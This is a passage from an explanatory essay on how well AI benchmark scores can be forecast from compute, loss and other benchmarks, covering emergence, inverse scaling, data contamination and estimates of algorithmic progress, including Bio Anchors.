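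When extended by one order of magnitude, the S-curves missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult language tasks, by six percentage points on average, and the errors grew with longer extrapolations. GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as PaLM, so a forecaster in spring 2022 had to extrapolate slightly less than one order of magnitude. McAleese's miss of seven points is therefore about what one would expect from this method. A forecaster at the end of 2020 would have had to extrapolate about two orders of magnitude in scaled compute from GPT-3.

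Epoch AI also found that the method can't predict far ahead when all the models in the fit score near chance and scores then rise steeply. MMLU was in almost exactly this situation in 2020.

Individual tasks were much harder to predict than averages. The error was below 10% for more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks, but far larger for some, especially multiple-choice ones. The curves still did better than a simple baseline that used each task's average score.

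Extrapolation is difficult partly because no single curve suits every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks that improve steadily, tasks that level off and tasks that get worse with scale, and it trains a neural network to extend accuracy curves without assuming a shape. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves. But its inputs include the model's earlier accuracy on the task and its losses on individual tokens. A forecaster in 2020 had no such data for GPT-4, because OpenAI had not begun to train it.

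Epoch AI also predicted that a future model would reach 80% on BIG-Bench, roughly human level, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance by 5 × 10^26. Zheng and colleagues measured 84.9% on BIG-Bench Hard for GPT-4, which used a third of the compute in Epoch's central estimate. This doesn't show that the forecast was too cautious, partly because Zheng and colleagues let the model reason step by step before it answered. OpenAI had also found parts of BIG-Bench in GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its own results.

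### OpenAI's forecast for programming problems

As with its loss forecast, OpenAI could use small models trained with GPT-4's own methods, which outsiders didn't have. Before the run finished, it recorded predictions for HumanEval based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the small models. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%.

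OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This is the best evidence that anyone can predict a benchmark score from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But the formula needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems when Chen and colleagues tested it, so an outsider with only that result could not have fitted the formula.

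According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when researchers control the training, but the relationship is much noisier across models from different developers. This is partly because post-training brings out different amounts of ability in models trained with similar compute.

### Predicting GPT-4 from its other scores

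Another way to reduce this noise is to measure a model's scale by its scores on common benchmarks instead of by compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this for about 100 publicly available models.

Ruan and colleagues' main analysis covers 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. The eight benchmarks include MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, so much of the information in the eight scores is redundant. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, close to a general average, explained nearly 80% of the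 variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

The method replaces one equation with two. Earlier work, including Finnveden's and Owen's, in effect used

score = σ(a + b·log C)

where σ is the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and C is training compute. Ruan and colleagues instead write

score = σ(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)

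S = θ·log C + ν

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three combinations, or capability factors. The first equation is the same for every model. In the second, θ and ν vary by model family, because some developers get more capability from the same compute. Within a family, the main factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The first equation can predict GPT-4's scores even though the model's compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues tested the equation on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which an AI agent has to act over many steps. They fitted it to the weaker models and held out the best 10%, which included GPT-4 in both cases. The predictions for GPT-4 were close to its actual scores, although every model in the fit had scored more than ten points lower. Programming ability, as measured by HumanEval, had a large weight in both fits.

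Ruan and colleagues also guarded against hindsight better than most. They published their fitted equations for several other tasks in May 2024, then tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models used to fit the equations. The predictions held up well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise concludes that laws like theirs predict scores more accurately than laws based on compute or parameter counts.

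However, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the other standard benchmarks, which can be measured only after the model exists. Unlike the retrodiction, their method doesn't predict when a model with those results will arrive.

To predict in advance, a forecaster would have to use the second equation, which requires θ and ν for the future model's family. For GPT-4, that means knowing how efficiently OpenAI's 2022 methods turned compute into capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* raises the further problem that developers increasingly train on benchmark tasks. This can make scores look more predictable than the underlying abilities are, and it mixes the effect of scale with that of a model's date. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) includes differences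 between families in a similar law, but a forecaster still needs data on the future model's family.

Nobody could have used the method in 2019. MMLU, HumanEval, GSM8K and the two agent benchmarks did not exist yet. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models are enough for good predictions, but those models come from families such as Llama-2, Llama-3 and Falcon, all from 2023 or later. In 2019 a forecaster had only the four sizes of GPT-2. Three factors can exactly reproduce any differences among four models, so the fit would have given no information about a fifth.

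## Why are individual tasks harder to predict than loss?

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so each one changes it only slightly. A benchmark score usually comes from a few hundred or a few thousand questions, each scored as right or wrong. A forecaster can therefore predict a model's loss very accurately and still be far off on a particular task.

### When every token has to be right

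Suppose the answer to a question is ten tokens long and only an exact match counts. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.90, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability 0.90^10, or 35%. At 0.99 per token, the figure is 90%.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
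| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give the general formula

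accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

where p is the chance of getting one token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer. They acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent, but the formula produces curves much like the published ones.

Under the formula, a small error in the predicted loss can also become a large error in the predicted score when answers are long. If the forecaster expects a per-token probability of 0.90 and is off by up to 0.05 nats, the true score is between 86% and 95% on a one-token answer, but between 21% and 57% on a ten-token answer. The formula also uses the loss on the answers themselves, which a scaling law for web text doesn't provide.

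Small test sets make individual tasks even harder to predict. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each problem would score zero on a 164-problem benchmark about 85% of the time, so a zero doesn't show whether the model is making progress. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more test questions for two arithmetic tasks, all the GPT-3 models they tested scored above chance, and accuracy improved smoothly with size.

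### The wrong options on a multiple-choice test

MMLU performance is hard to predict because of the wrong options, not answer length, since each answer is a single letter. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.40. It answers correctly if it divides the other 0.60 equally among the three wrong letters, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.60 on one of them. The loss on the correct letter is 0.92 nats in both cases.

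*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced where predictability disappears. It tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute. On the harder set of ARC science questions, the log probability of the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the available options added up to one reduced that share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

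Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one. This may be because a model learns what kind of answer fits before it learns which answer is correct. For example, a small model might give 0.002 to the right option and 0.001 to each wrong one, and answer correctly. A larger model might give 0.30 to the right option and 0.35 to a tempting wrong one. Its loss on the right answer is much lower, 1.2 nats instead of 6.2, but it gets the question wrong.

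The effects of wrong options on the score don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another makes no difference unless one of them is competing with the right answer. To predict the score, a forecaster would need to know the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think it may be possible to fit trends for the wrong options, but they found that for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

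### Is emergence an effect of the scoring?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It argues that, by definition, nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance on MMLU appeared emergent in 2020, when only the largest GPT-3 model scored clearly above chance.

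Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the sudden jumps come mostly from the choice of score. They scored the GPT-3 models' answers to two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, in two ways. Accuracy jumped at the largest model sizes, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. When they rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to improve suddenly, the jumps disappeared. For this they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (one for the right option and zero for the rest).

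*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises two objections. The first is that the formula Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to screen BIG-Bench for emergence can miss an obvious jump. The formula divides the total gain in score by a typical step between neighbouring models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the result is 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The second objection is that the explanation fails on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

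Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence against a pure scoring effect in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them at equal loss. On eight of 12 benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then scores began to climb. On MMLU and its Chinese equivalent, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score showed the same turning point.

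The Brier score did improve somewhat before that point, but the models were not necessarily learning the task. A model that confidently picks one of four options at random gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets a better (lower) score of 0.75, even though neither has any information about which option is correct.

Chance during training can also make individual tasks harder to predict. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting parameters, among other things. When the models added numbers longer than those in training, their results fell into two clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Near the point where an ability emerges, two runs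 with the same compute can perform quite differently.

So scoring explains many of the reported jumps, especially on tasks with long answers, but probably not all of them. The dispute matters less for the retrodiction, because a forecaster with only published accuracy figures would have seen a flat line either way. The threshold of 2.2 nats doesn't help either, because it applies only to Du and colleagues' own text and tokenizer.

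### Tasks that get worse with scale

Larger language models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks, described in *Inverse Scaling*. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11, after testing them on models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. People find many of these tasks easy. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. In another, it has to answer a question about π after the prompt redefines π as 462. Larger models have learned more strongly how words are usually spelled and what π usually means, and they rely less on the prompt.

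In Hindsight Neglect, the task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, takes the bet and wins. The expected result is a loss of $89, so the correct answer is no. The worked examples in the prompt are misleading because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. A model could learn from them to calculate the expected value or just to check whether the person won, but only the calculation gives the right answer to the final question.

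Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested all 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still got worse with size. On six others, including Hindsight Neglect, scores fell at first and then rose, and on the remaining one they improved. They suggest that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. On this explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can ignore it and do the real one. They did not test this directly.

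PaLM had therefore reversed the Hindsight Neglect trend before OpenAI released GPT-4. But a task can remain unsolved after its trend reverses. On several tasks the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, and McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 correcting a spelling mistake that it was supposed to copy. Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on a task in which the model must ignore instructions hidden in its input.

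A forecaster who fits a rising S-curve to every benchmark can't predict any of this. Extending the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect would have predicted a further decline, but performance rose.

### Training data, prompts and leaked questions

Even when scores improve steadily, the curve may apply only to one way of training and testing. Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example to the prompts for the four tasks on which PaLM still got worse with size. With the same models, three of the trends became U-shaped and one became flat.

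*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares two sets of experiments that shared some training data and benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores in one set rose and fell as loss improved, while scores in the other followed a clean curve. The experiments differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. In one comparison, when loss was measured on a web collection called C4, models trained on another collection, RedPajama, seemed to improve faster on a question-answering task than models trained on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the order reversed.

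The training data can also determine whether a model learns a task at all. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained one series of models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics and another on C4 alone. The C4 models improved on general questions but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. A forecaster who knew only the C4 models' training compute would have badly overestimated their code and mathematics scores.

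Benchmark material in the training data can also distort scores by raising them. OpenAI deliberately included part of GSM8K's training set, though not its test questions, in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the benchmark, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from training on similar problems. GPT-4's training data also contained a minority of the questions on the human exams. For each exam, OpenAI ran a second version without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

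### Why OpenAI's HumanEval forecast worked

OpenAI's advance forecast of GPT-4's programming ability was accurate partly because it avoided most of these problems. HumanEval has no wrong options to choose between, and the small models used for the forecast shared GPT-4's training methods. OpenAI also forecast the logarithm of the pass rate, which keeps changing when the pass rate is close to zero. In the all-or-nothing formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy is L × loss, so if the loss on the answers follows a power law, this measure does too. The formula doesn't describe real programming problems exactly, because many different programs can pass the same tests, but it suggests why the fit might work.

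The forecast covered only problems that the small models could sometimes solve, so it left out abilities they lacked completely, which forecasters would most like to know about. OpenAI also noted that performance on a single problem sometimes got worse with scale.

An accurate forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate doesn't directly give the benchmark score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%. But averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%, the same as for a model that solves both problems 30% of the time. To predict GPT-4's 67.0% on HumanEval, a forecaster would also need to know how its pass rates varied between problems and to estimate them for the 15 hardest problems, which OpenAI left out of its forecast.

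### Four recent results

Research from 2025 and 2026 seems to disagree about how predictable benchmark scores are. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024. They found that scores came close to following a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

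Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic. In December 2025 they proposed skipping the loss and predicting accuracy directly from compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. The formula was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

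Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct formula with two-stage methods like the one Meta used for its 2024 Llama 3 models. By their account, Meta first predicted the loss on the correct answers from compute, then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy. In their experiments, two-stage methods had about three times the average error of the direct formula, apparently because errors in the first stage carried over into the second. The retrodiction is also a two-stage forecast, and it starts from a less relevant loss, measured on general text instead of the benchmark's answers.

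*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, September 2025) backtested how far ahead such forecasts work, using Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. It used models trained with less compute to predict how often the one trained with the most would solve GSM8K problems. Forecasts from compute became reliable when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When the models had 10,000 attempts at each problem, the fit needed models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

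They found a more stable relationship between the pass rate and the probability that a model gives to a benchmark's own written solutions. The fitted constants in this formula barely changed even when they used only models trained with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. This doesn't show that the pass rate can be forecast that far ahead, because the formula needs the larger model's probability for those solutions as an input. It also predicted the final pass rate only about as well as the other formulas did. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its main exponent was stable over only two orders of magnitude.

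*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the four, argues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as their training data are the same. It takes this claim mainly from a 2025 paper by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, and checks it on a few easy benchmarks with two Transformer designs of up to 134 million parameters. It states that the relationship does not hold when the data change.

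| Study | Predicts scores from | What stayed the same | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Loss | Benchmark and text used to measure loss | Tested the fit, not a forecast |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Data, design and training recipe | Up to 6.7 times |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues | Compute, or probability of written solutions | Model family and data | About 100 times, from compute |
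| Lourie, Cho and colleagues | Loss | Training data | Tested equal loss, not a forecast |

Much of the disagreement comes from these differences. A factor of 6.7 is less than one order of magnitude, well inside the range in which the Pythia forecasts worked. Krajewski and colleagues also left out models that scored less than five points above chance, which removes the flat part of the curve where forecasts go wrong. They used popular benchmarks on which models of this size make visible progress. The 46 tasks in the other analysis were more varied, and some of the irregular ones might show a more regular trend with a wider range of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models' losses were too similar, but showed one in another set that covered a wider range of losses.

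The idea that equal loss gives equal capability is also compatible with the 39% figure, and Lourie is the lead author of both papers. If models with the same loss get the same score, they all lie on one curve, but that curve can still be flat, bend or turn downwards. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes followed the same MMLU curve, yet nobody could have predicted the rise from the part where loss was above 2.2 nats.

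The differences in setting don't explain everything. Controlling the data more carefully won't make a task regular if it really gets worse with scale, and nobody has shown how to identify such tasks in advance. Krajewski and colleagues also accept that their formula may not carry over to other training recipes or to models after post-training.

### Four orders of magnitude from the target

A forecaster who starts from GPT-2 has to predict across four orders of magnitude of compute without knowing GPT-4's training data or design. None of these studies shows that this works for an individual task. The Pythia forecasts from compute failed at half that distance or a little more, even though all the models shared the same data and design. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* gives some idea of how much error changing both would add. Standard formulas had errors around four times as large on model families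 with different data and designs as on new runs of familiar models. The formulas were given the true loss, so a forecaster who also had to predict the loss would probably have done worse.

Waiting until the end of 2020 shortens the distance to 1.8 orders of magnitude, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is just within the range of the Pythia backtest, but the backtest could use many partly trained models from the same family. Krajewski and colleagues' formula has two unknown constants, and GPT-3's one MMLU score above chance can't determine both, so the forecaster has to guess the exponent α:

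| Assumed α | Predicted MMLU score for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 88% |

GPT-4's actual score of 86.4% corresponds to an exponent of about 0.46. Nothing available in 2020 suggested that value. The exponents in the Pythia study, which used a slightly different formula, ranged from about 0.12 to 0.58 depending on the benchmark and the number of attempts.

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict, as Owen's backtest for Epoch AI showed, because unusual tasks have less influence on them. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have predicted a large improvement across most benchmarks, with a wide range for each one. Predicting GPT-4's score on GSM8K would have required knowing that OpenAI would train it on similar problems, which compute figures don't include.

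## How much progress does a forecast miss if it counts only compute?

Compute figures leave out algorithmic progress, the gain from better methods and data. Most central estimates for language models put this gain between 2× and 10× a year, and several are close to 3×. Over the 27 months from GPT-3's release to the end of GPT-4's training, a gain of 3× a year compounds to about 12×, on top of the 64× increase in compute. But a forecaster who uses a scaling law for Transformers has already counted some of this, because part of the measured gain comes from running the same methods with more compute.

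### Effective compute

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers hold performance fixed and work out how much less training compute a newer method needs to reach it. Effective compute combines this gain with the growth in actual compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

Suppose the compute of the largest training run grows 5× a year and methods become 3× as efficient each year. After three years:

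compute: 5³ = 125

efficiency: 3³ = 27

effective compute: 125 × 27 = 3,375

After three years, a new model should perform as well as one trained with the old methods and 3,375 times the original compute. A forecaster who counts only compute would expect that performance after five years. Efficiency accounts for 41% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

How much progress a compute-only forecast misses depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth at about 5× a year for compute and 2× to 6× a year for efficiency. At those rates, a three-year forecast that counts only compute would miss an efficiency gain of 8× to 216×. The forum post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects estimates of software's share of AI progress that range from 5% to about 50%.

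### From image classifiers to language models

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and counted the operations this took. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. The required compute therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year.

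The 44× gain is sensitive to details such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×.

Progress in translation was much faster. In the same paper, the 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of 3.9× a year. This estimate comes from a single pair of models, but translation is much closer to language modelling than image classification is.

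Hernandez and Brown thought their ImageNet figure was more likely to understate progress than to overstate it, because it starts from AlexNet's level of performance and leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. They also multiplied OpenAI's estimate of 300,000-fold growth in compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 to get 7.5 million-fold growth in effective compute.

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate for language models from more than 200 published test results between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more useful over time:

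L = A / (N·e^(at))^α + B / (D·e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens. Most versions leave out the floor because the data were too poor to estimate it. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

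Across the model versions tested, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 64×. The preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of 22,000×. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to compare. Developers also tended to introduce new methods and larger models together, so their effects are hard to separate.

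A more basic problem is that the formula assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues that this could strongly bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this objection is potentially devastating.

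### Later estimates

*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices customers pay to run models. For leading models, the price of a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. The efficiency gain is about 3× a year after limiting the data to open models, to remove the effect of competition, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and relates their positions to training compute and release date. It estimates an efficiency gain of 6× a year, or 9× (range 3× to 40×) for the models with the best methods at each date.

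*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that the price study, Ho and colleagues' result and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all imply a halving time of six to eight months. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but making a model cheaper to run is different from making it cheaper to train.

The highest estimate, 16× to 60× a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far. A reader of the forum version objected that the result came mainly from including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute.

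Even if the MIRI figure is accurate, it is unsuitable for predicting when a capability first appears. Later developers can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but the larger model has to exist first. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval |
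|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification | 1.7× | none given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation | 3.9× | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | Language-model loss | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16× to 60× | – |
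| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

### Do the gains grow with compute?

Most of these estimates treat efficiency as improving with time, but Gundlach and colleagues think much of the improvement comes from scale. They retrained small models, changing one component at a time, and most changes saved less than half the compute. Switching from an old recurrent network to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

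The Transformer's advantage over the recurrent network rose from 7.9× to 29× when they set a lower target loss. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network to Transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and data (the Chinchilla correction) | 3.7× |
| All other changes | 2.6× |
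| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the first two rows, and both of those gains increase with compute.

The 352× is the least certain number in the table because the largest recurrent networks in the study used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage at only about 10×, using a formula that gives both designs the same slope.

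Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much slower progress would look without growth in compute, using the larger totals from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but 155-fold for models held at 10^18 FLOP. The time it takes for the compute needed for a given level of performance to halve lengthens from about 7 months to about 13.

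Scale may matter even more than this. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a fixed gain of 2×. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× and 20×, both increasing with compute. But filtering the training data seems to help small runs more than large ones, which is evidence in the other direction.

More compute may also help researchers find improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

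How much algorithmic progress a forecaster should add to a scaling law depends on the architecture the law describes. The Kaplan laws describe Transformers, so their slope already includes the Transformer's growing advantage over recurrent networks. Removing that advantage from Gundlach and colleagues' total leaves a gain of about 10×, or 1.5× a year from 2017 to 2023. Better tokenizers and data, which the total excludes, might add up to another factor of five, which would raise the rate to 1.9× a year. Adding the full 3× a year to a Transformer law would count part of the gain twice, but someone extending Baidu's 2017 curves for recurrent networks would need to add the full 3×.

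A forecast that counts only compute is most likely to miss improvements in training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment with one model recipe and one text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The researchers trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12× as much compute, and switching from GPT-2's recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to 3.7×. Making both changes was equivalent to about 15×, or 1.57× a year, far less than the 44× from multiplying the separate gains.

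The largest of these runs used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute, so the result may not hold for leading models. The researchers suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and poor text.

### Bio Anchors

A low estimate of algorithmic progress can shift a long-range forecast by many years. The best-known example is a 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimated when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

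The report compares the effective compute that such a system would need with the amount that developers could afford in each year. To estimate the compute needed, Cotra used several reference points from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. The highest was about 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she spread 90% of the probability over these reference points and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. To estimate what developers could afford, she multiplied spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic progress.

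The Bio Anchors report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, revisited the report in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that its inputs for spending and hardware prices had been close to what happened. But the report used a rate of about 30% a year for algorithmic progress, while Epoch AI's estimate of the actual rate was 200% a year, or a tripling each year.

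Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for ImageNet and an older review's range of 13 to 36 months, then assumed slower progress. A gain of 30% a year means a halving time of 32 months, twice the ImageNet figure. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark like ImageNet but not for transformative AI, which might also depend on progress in several separate areas.

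These reasons were sensible, but Hernandez and Brown had given others for adjusting in the opposite direction, and their translation result implied progress of 3.9× a year. Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and when she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said that many of its inputs were uncertain.

Alexander explains the error by saying that matching AlexNet was an easy task, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains. Hernandez and Brown's data provide little support for this, because the halving time on a harder ImageNet target was 17 months, almost the same as for matching AlexNet. The difference between images and language seems to have mattered more.

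### Two sets of growth figures

Alexander's review compares expected growth in effective compute of 3.6× a year with actual growth of 10.7×. It draws on John Crox's 2025 update of a related model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson estimated the compute requirement the same way as Cotra, but also modelled how AI would speed up AI research. Crox puts the model's expected growth at 2.5× and actual growth at about 12×.

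| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, Alexander | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× |
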